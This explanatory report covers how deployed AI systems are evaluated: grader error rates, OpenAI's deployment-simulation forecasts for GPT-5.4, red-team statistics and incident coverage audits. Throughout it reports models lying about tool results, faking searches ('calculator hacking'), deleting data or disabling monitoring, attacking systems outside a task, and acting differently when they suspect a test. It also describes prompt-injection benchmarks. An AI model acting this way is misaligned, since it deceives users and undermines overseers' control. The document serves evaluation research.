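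The raw number of flags can also hide an improvement. If an update cut the real failures by 65%, from 10 to 3.5, the total would fall only from 109 to 103.

The formula recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000, but a tiny error in the false-positive rate would change the result substantially. The company would calculate 21 failures per 100,000 if it believed that rate was 0.09%, and slightly below zero if it believed the rate was 0.11%. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 384,000 acceptable conversations, nearly four times as many as in the sample. Even if the company knew the grader's error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a 95% interval from 0 to about 33 failures per 100,000.

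For rare failures, having people review all 109 flags is much better. They would find the 9 real failures, and dividing by the grader's 90% sensitivity would give an estimate of 10 failures, with an interval of about 5 to 19. The company could estimate sensitivity by mixing known failures into the sample. But these may be more obvious than natural ones, which would make the grader seem more sensitive than it is.

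This approach relies on the reviewers being right. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate ChatGPT's responses in serious mental health situations, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

The formula works better for common behaviours. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals that allow for errors in measuring the grader's accuracy as well as chance variation in the sample. The researchers tested the method on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For all seven graders examined in this setting, using the same number of human labels alone would have been at least as precise as the corrected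 estimate.

In another method, prediction-powered inference, people label a random part of the sample. The company calculates the average difference between the grader's labels and the human labels, then subtracts it from the grader's overall result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this method gives more precise estimates than the formula above.

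However, Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can give biased results if failures are more common in the human-labelled set than in the traffic. Companies often build such sets deliberately because they need enough failures to measure sensitivity. The formula still works if the grader's error rates on real failures and on acceptable outputs are the same in both sets.

A grader that has agreed with human labels may stop doing so if users start writing in another language or about new subjects. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's system for requests in Russian and English, advises rechecking graders against human labels before using them in another deployment.

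### Rerunning the earlier tests

A developer can also rerun its pre-release tests on the live system. Because the test questions stay the same, a large change in the score probably means the system has changed. Each result also has a known configuration, so an investigator can compare it directly with the pre-release result.

The tests need to go through the same product that customers use. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to the product and reports that the company's API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, was unaffected. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule.

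A change to Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug also cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). A test sent through the API would have missed the bug, and so would a test in Claude Code that never left a session idle.

Testing the right product may still miss problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025. One bug initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

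A rough calculation shows how hard such a fault is to detect. Suppose a model normally gets 90% on a test of 1,000 questions. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and the model failed all of those, its score would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Chance alone can move the score by almost 2 points either way. In the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, which on the same assumption would have lowered the score by 14 points, a drop that is easy to notice.

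Anthropic said it had since developed more sensitive evaluations and would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also said users' reports had helped it isolate the faults.

Customers can check for unannounced model updates themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. The checks compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens and found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. Many endpoints don't return these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that doesn't need them and costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives.

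These checks can't show whether a change is harmful, but deployers can use them to decide when to run a fuller test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers write down what the model must and must not do, then test the riskiest situations before accepting an update. For the rent agent, one rule could be that it must check whether a charge went through before repeating it.

Rerunning old tests can't reveal failures they don't cover, and the model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Testing an agent with the live payment tool could also charge a real tenant, so the company would need a test account that behaves like a real one. If that account rejected duplicate charges, the new test would have the same flaw that made the original test look reassuring.

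### Studying users and outcomes

Logs record what a system did, and a field study can show how that affected people. Researchers choose an outcome, follow people who use the system, and compare them with people who don't. The comparison is most convincing if researchers choose at random who gets the system.

For example, the property company could randomly assign half of its buildings to the agent and half to human clerks for three months, then compare overcharges, complaints and missed loan payments. Suppose clerks double-charge in 0.1% of payments and the agent in 0.28%. The study would need about 9,200 payments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because payments from the same building aren't fully independent. The comparison would show whether replacing the agent with clerks would help, which the company couldn't learn from the agent's failure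 rate alone.

Field studies are slow. One workshop participant told NIST that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. By then the developer may have replaced the model. A study of a few thousand people would also probably miss a harm that affects one user in a million.

A staged release can let a developer compare versions more quickly. The developer gives an update to a random 5% of users and compares their complaints and outcomes with everyone else's before releasing it more widely. Anthropic was already deploying changes to small groups first, but this didn't prevent the faults of August 2025.

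### Pooling users' reports

Users notice problems that a company hasn't thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) proposes collecting many people's reports about one system and searching them for patterns. People report specific experiences, an administrator analyses the reports as they accumulate, and certain patterns trigger action. For example, a hospital might find that its AI note-taker tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule.

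An incident database usually records events serious or strange enough to make the news. Pooled reports can cover small problems that matter only because they keep happening. Dai and colleagues point to the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and a later analysis of pooled reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

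Users helped expose GPT-4o's excessive flattery by sharing examples on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues consider this partly luck, because the flattery affected many people and made entertaining screenshots. Reports of a fault that gave a few hundred users slightly wrong tax advice would probably not have spread in the same way.

The administrator has to decide how many reports justify an alarm. Suppose a kind of complaint normally arrives four times a week and 12 arrive this week. If complaints arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of getting 12 or more in a week is about 1 in 1,100. But an administrator who checks 100 such kinds of complaint every week makes 5,200 checks a year and should expect about five false alarms at that threshold. Dai and colleagues describe a statistical test that controls the risk of false alarms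 while reports keep arriving, although extending such tests to more complicated questions remains difficult.

Like incident counts, the number of reports can jump because of publicity or growing use, and it can also jump because of an organised campaign. Many people won't report at all, and according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, not every developer gives them a way to.

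A developer that runs a reporting system can check reports against its logs and fix the fault, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside group that runs one can apply public pressure, but it has less information and its funding is often uncertain. Dai and colleagues know of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

Pooled reports are most useful for deciding what to measure. If 12 tenants complain of duplicate charges, the company can search its logs for repeated payments and calculate how often they happen.

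### Harms outside the conversation

All these methods can miss harm that doesn't appear in any one message. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversations. A grader that reads one message at a time would overlook a user who becomes more isolated over several weeks. Giving the grader the user's whole history would help, but would also require analysing much more private information.

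Some harms happen after the log ends. If someone follows a chatbot's advice to stop taking a medicine and falls ill three months later, the log may show only a polite exchange with a grateful user. The person harmed may never have used the system. To find such cases, a company would have to follow people over time or connect its logs with other records, such as those of payment disputes or hospital visits. Even then, it would need a comparison group, because some people fall ill or miss payments for reasons unrelated to AI.

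Widely spread effects are even harder to evaluate. Rao and colleagues note that it is hard to observe AI's full effects on society through chat data, and to track models that anyone can download. Nobody has a complete log of how people use a downloadable model, so nobody can draw a random sample of that use.

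## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

Developers rarely publish a forecast of how often a model will misbehave and then measure how often it does. The most detailed attempt is a study OpenAI released in June 2026. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 and usually got the direction of large changes right. But one forecast was off by a factor of 21, and on the score OpenAI had chosen in advance, the method did no better than assuming nothing would change. Neither this method nor most red-teaming can measure severe failures that occur once in millions of conversations.

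### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI's method is deployment simulation, which means replaying earlier real conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
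2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method replays only one response per conversation, so it can't show how users would have reacted to that response. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

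The replayed messages are a random sample of ordinary use, and models have trouble telling them from real conversations. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4. A GPT-5 grader checked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were harmful or disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

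The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of conversations, already used in OpenAI's system cards, in which earlier models had misbehaved. To convert its scores into rates in ordinary use, the researchers used data from the three earlier models to fit a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate. They then applied that line to GPT-5.4's score. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and this comparison was possible for only nine categories.

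They preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they filed them publicly before looking at the results:

- **H1:** Simulation forecasts rates better than assuming no change.
- **H2:** Simulation forecasts rates better than Challenging Prompts.
- **H3:** No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT responses.

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, though they might have picked up hints about the model's behaviour before filing the final forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

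### How to measure a forecast's error

The study's main error measure is the larger rate divided by the smaller:

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

Here r₁ is the forecast and r₂ the observed rate. If the observed rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1.

This measure doesn't work if either rate is zero. The researchers therefore calculated each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N the number of responses. With no failures in 200,000 responses, the rate becomes 0.25 per 100,000.

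The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. In 700,000 responses, that means about 246 cases instead of about 12, a difference far too large to be chance. The forecast was for a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

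For H1 and H2, the researchers used a different score, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast rate *p* were correct:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The score gives more weight to common behaviours, whereas the ratio is the same for a rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 as for a rise from 200 to 400.

### Good at large changes, ordinary overall

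The table shows six of the 20 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
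| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Lying about tools is the method's best result. The rate tripled between models, and the replay showed this almost exactly.

Simulation also did well at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 comparable rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts for 7. Three of the misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Excluding extremism narrows the gap to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation got 8 directions right and Challenging Prompts 9, so neither did much better than chance.

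Forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. Much of this correlation comes from some behaviours being far more common than others in every model, so it is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it appears. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change. The median error was about 1.5 for both.

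On the preregistered score, simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If chance alone decided which method did better in each category, simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. These results therefore do not support H1.

Three categories largely decided that average. Simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Leaving out calculator hacking would not have reversed the result, but leaving out fabricated facts would have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the grader for fabricated facts as less precise than the others.

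The study attributes the weak overall result partly to the fact that most rates hardly changed. In the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8. This comparison slightly favours simulation, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of those categories. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change.

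The result for H2 looks better but does not clearly confirm it. Simulation beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers had found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, and each correction weakened the case for simulation. One mistake was in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

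| Version of the analysis | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated forecasts, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers reported these changes themselves and said that the final H2 result should not be called confirmatory. Without the preregistration, outsiders could not have seen how much the p-values changed.

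### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, which is consistent with H3. The 0.003% threshold comes from the sample size. At that rate, 700,000 responses would contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than 10 is 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten new kinds of behaviour raises the overall risk of missing one to 5%.

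This calculation assumes that the audit always notices a behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The only direct evidence for this is a retrospective finding that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was a fairly easy test. A subtler behaviour with ten examples among 700,000 responses might well go unnoticed.

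### Imperfect replay and changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. The researchers separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any difference from the observed rate must come from the replay or from chance.

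The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. Suppose the observed rate is 20 per 100,000, replaying the model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying the previous model's conversations gives 15. Replaying halves the rate, and using the older conversations then raises it by half. The forecast of 15 is therefore off by a factor of about 1.3, although the replay alone is off by a factor of 2.

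For GPT-5.4, the replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the replay must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated responses with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict how people will use a new model.

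Changes in traffic could still matter more in future, because these models were fairly similar and a model with a major new ability might attract requests that no old conversation contains. Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the median category, they varied more during a single model's release than they changed from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of this variation. The study therefore suggests replaying only the most recent conversations.

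### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay because they depend on files, websites and other services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to some services. A judge model was then asked to identify the real run in pairs of one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

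A simulated tool's response can be convincing but wrong in the one respect that matters. In the invented rent case, for example, the simulated payment tool rejected duplicate charges.

OpenAI has since used the method for two more releases. In July 2026 it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data or disabling monitoring without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 in employees' coding tasks. OpenAI reports that monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. This supports the method, but the forecast was slightly easier than one based only on the previous model, because some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

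A week after OpenAI published that result, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was reportedly involved. The forecast had correctly predicted that the model would be more inclined to get around restrictions. But it covered ordinary coding work, and OpenAI described the absolute rates as low, so it gave no particular reason to expect an attack on another company during a hacking test.

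OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags when runs in which either model mentioned a test were excluded. The remaining runs may include some in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

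The later releases also showed how easily a forecast can become impossible to check. OpenAI said it could not fairly compare its forecasts of GPT-5.5's behaviour with the outcomes because it had changed its simulation software so much since making them. Keeping the old grader and software running until the check is complete would prevent this.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* tests WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, contributed by people who got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to share what they wrote. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five newer models, then compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

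The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to tell whether a problem is half as common in a new model. In the main study, which covered three models, replaying WildChat correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

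WildChat did reveal some faults specific to newer models. Replaying its conversations through GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking about as often as in real use, even though they took place long before that fault existed.

The forecasts were far worse for six categories that the researchers associated with agents, including lying about tools and misreporting finished work, with errors about 37 times those in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, so the 37 is best read as "much worse". The forecasts were fairly clearly worse for these categories because the sampled conversations were so short. About two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

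Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts for concealed uncertainty about three times worse. An outside auditor could therefore produce a useful rough forecast for ordinary chatbots, but somebody would have to collect and publish realistic agent tasks before auditors could do the same for agents.

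### What these comparisons leave out

All these forecasts are for fairly common behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lower limit for such forecasts at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would happen about once a day in a product that handles 10 million conversations a day.

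Sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards would lower this limit, but only if the developer knows which situations are risky and the old conversations include some of them. Researchers are also developing ways to search directly for rare behaviours. *PosteriorBench* (2026) evaluates methods for finding likely transcripts in which a model shows a given behaviour, using simple examples such as swearing or switching languages.

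The main study also excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, companies using the API, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It would have excluded the rent agent. A developer can't assume that the same errors apply to the excluded traffic, since companies add their own system prompts and tools.

Finally, the same grader labelled the replayed and the real responses, so the comparison measures only how well one set of its labels predicts the other. If the grader misses half of all failures in both sets, the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice the forecast. False alarms can also hide errors. If the true rates are 12 per 100,000 in the simulation and 4 in real use, the forecast is too high by a factor of 3. But if the grader also flags 30 acceptable responses per 100,000 in each set,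 the measured rates are 42 and 34, and the forecast appears too high by a factor of only 1.2.

### When a good test looks wrong

A warning can look like a false alarm if the developer responds by fixing the problem or cancelling the release, because the predicted harm then never appears.

Suppose a developer tests for 100 possible faults, 20 of which would harm users if nobody fixed them:

| | Test raises an alarm | Test raises no alarm |
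|---|---|---|
| Would harm users | 16 | 4 |
| Would not harm users | 8 | 72 |

Repairs made before release can make a good test look worse than useless in the records kept afterwards. Suppose a test raises alarms for 24 faults, 16 of which are harmful, and misses four other harmful faults. It has caught 80% of the harmful faults, and two-thirds of its alarms are right. If the developer successfully repairs all 24 faults before release, the records will show 24 alarms followed by no harm and four harmful faults with no alarm.

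The same problem affects evidence on deployment simulation. The study covers only models that OpenAI released, and OpenAI says it has already used insights from the method to guide repairs and release decisions. If the simulation led OpenAI to change a model, there is no outcome to compare with the earlier version's forecast. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. A version that failed such a test might leave no record of ordinary use.

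Looking only at alarms that nobody acted on avoids part of the problem. If the developer in the example had repaired 12 of the 24 faults, chosen at random, about 8 of the other 12 would have caused harm, which would reveal the test's true accuracy. But developers tend to ignore the alarms that look least serious, so the test looks less accurate than it is.

A better approach is to keep the forecast for each version and replay the same conversations through the model before and after the repair. The replay shows whether the repair changed the model's behaviour, but not whether the original fault would have hurt anyone.

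Applying a new test to models that are already in use also helps. The retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 can't have influenced those releases, so they avoid this bias. However, the researchers could already have known how the models had behaved, which weakens the forecasts in a different way.

### How much a clean red-team result proves

Red-teaming usually aims to find failures rather than to forecast how often they will happen, but developers often cite a clean result as evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026) works out how strong that evidence is.

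The calculation compares two hypotheses: that a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, and that it fails only half as often. If the model passes all *n* prompts in a test, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A value near 1 means the developer has learned almost nothing from the test. The table applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark.

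| Higher failure rate, *p* | Shift in the odds towards the safer hypothesis | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14-fold | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3-fold | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03-fold | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003-fold | 460,514 |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 and almost worthless against 1 in 10,000.

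A single failure can be evidence for a lower failure rate. If the higher rate being considered is 1 in 100, a developer would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, one failure favours it, but only by a factor of about 1.5. Either way, the failure proves that the behaviour is possible, which may be all the developer needs to know if the behaviour is dangerous enough.

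These figures are for a fixed list of prompts. A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the odds shift ninefold towards safety, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would also break a safe model 85% of the time, the same result shifts the odds only 1.5-fold. Judging a red team therefore requires knowing how often its attacks succeed on safe models as well as unsafe ones.

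To estimate the 90%, the red team has to try its methods on a model known to have the fault, which developers rarely report doing. It also has to count trials correctly. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, they count as one trial because they aren't independent.

The analysis also compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the benchmarks imitate attackers rather than typical users, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

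Attack success rates also depend on how testers count attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates compare different quantities. For example, an attack that works on 1% of tries will work at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time, if the tries are independent. The 1% figure applies to a person who tries once, and the 63% figure to an attacker who tries 100 times.

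Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on the scenario. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never attacked a decoy system placed next to a difficult hacking task. The UK's AI Security Institute used a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Relying on OpenAI's own test alone would have led to overconfidence, but neither result translates directly into a rate in real use, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated.

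### Evidence from other laboratories and other fields

No other AI developer seems to have published a comparable set of frozen forecasts and outcomes. Anthropic has instead described cases that its tests missed. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a 24-hour period of alignment testing before the model became available in internal agent tools. About a dozen assessments ran in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by employees.

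In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. These cases show that careful testing can miss serious problems, but not how often, because they exclude cases where a test was right and the developer acted on it.

Medicine has more experience with tests that stand in for a real outcome. Doctors once gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, reasonably expecting that a steadier rhythm would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this around 1990. The drugs did steady the rhythm, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Likewise, a better score on an AI benchmark is useful only if it goes with fewer failures in use, so someone has to check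 whether it does.

Crash-test ratings for cars help predict deaths on the road. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Researchers could make this comparison because official records cover nearly every fatal crash, a car's design stays the same for years, and cars with poor ratings remained on sale. The same comparison is harder for AI because developers update their models every few months, record failures unevenly and try not to release the models that do worst.

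## What do incidents reveal about gaps in the tests?

Incident records can show a developer which kinds of failure its tests don't cover. If an incident is well documented, the developer can turn it into a test that fills one of those gaps.

### How a coverage audit works

A coverage audit compares the failures that have happened with the failures people test for. The auditor describes every incident and test case using the same few fields, such as what the agent was doing and what triggered the failure, then counts both in one table. The table below shows an invented audit for the developer of the rent-collecting agent. Each cell gives the number of incidents, then the number of test cases.

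| What sets off the failure | Taking payments | Sending email | Editing tenant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's message | 0 / 120 | 2 / 150 | 0 / 80 |
| An unclear request | 2 / 240 | 1 / 60 | 3 / 0 |
| A tool that times out | 4 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The developer has tested whether attackers can make the agent damage tenant records, but all four incidents involving those records happened without an attacker, so tests without an attacker are the first ones to add. Nobody has tested how the agent handles time-outs while sending email, and the lack of reports about them isn't evidence that it handles them well.

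A cell with many tests can still have a gap. For example, all 40 payment time-out tests used a simulated payment tool that rejected duplicate charges, so none of them could have produced a duplicate charge.

The number of gaps also depends on how finely the auditor divides the table. *The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) sorts its records by 12 deployment surfaces (kinds of product or component, such as coding agents) and eight families of trigger, which makes 96 cells. Adding its four levels of autonomy would make 384 cells for 487 records, and almost any set of tests would then seem to have many gaps.

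### The InjecAgent audit

*The Agent Incident Registry* includes a worked audit of InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases combine each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use.

AIR matched each InjecAgent case to the product it most resembles, assigning 434 to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. InjecAgent therefore covers three of the 12 surfaces. The matching takes some judgement, because the cases run in a generic agent framework and, taken literally, would all belong to one surface. A large number of cases also doesn't mean wide coverage, since ten more attacks would add 170 cases without filling another cell.

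All 1,054 cases involve an attacker. AIR contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of these did real harm. In some, agents ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to publish.

The figure of 92 overstates what InjecAgent could reasonably have covered. The paper's breakdowns imply that 44 of these failures involved physical machines without generative AI, which a benchmark for language agents wouldn't test. But InjecAgent also covers none of the 38 failures in which a generative system itself took the action, 34 of which were harmful.

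This is a gap in scope. AIR's counts can't show how much risk it leaves, because they reflect what gets published and not how often agents fail. Researchers publish attacks that hurt nobody, but a failure without an attacker probably becomes public mainly when it does damage, which would help explain why 87 of the 92 were harmful. AIR's paper warns against using its record counts to set priorities for benchmarks. InjecAgent was also designed to test prompt injection, so the gap matters mainly to a developer who treats a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general.

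AIR comes from employees of a company that sells agent-security products. They are using it to develop their own method of generating tests, so they have something to gain from finding gaps in other people's tests. But the central finding is easy to check because it follows from how InjecAgent builds its test cases.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in the public reports they collected for *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, but only two of the 72 incidents that had caused harm in ordinary use. Of those 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker. The collection is also biased towards what people publish, but Wang and colleagues turned many of the incidents into experiments, which provide better evidence.

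### Risks that developers and researchers expect

An auditor can also compare incidents with the risks that people write down in advance. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards that developers had posted on Hugging Face by July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The remaining cards mentioned risks 37,401 times. Removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks.

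They compared the developers' mentions with 967 risks that researchers had named in 43 frameworks, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The table breaks down each source by type of risk.

| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
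| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The largest mismatch is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, while developers rarely mentioned malicious use of any kind. Rao and colleagues describe malicious use and misinformation as blind spots for both developers and researchers. For malicious use, this fits developers much better, because the researchers' share (17%) is not far from the share of incidents (22%). Rao and colleagues also defend the researchers' greater attention to social and economic harm, because such harm develops slowly and seldom appears in the news as a single event.

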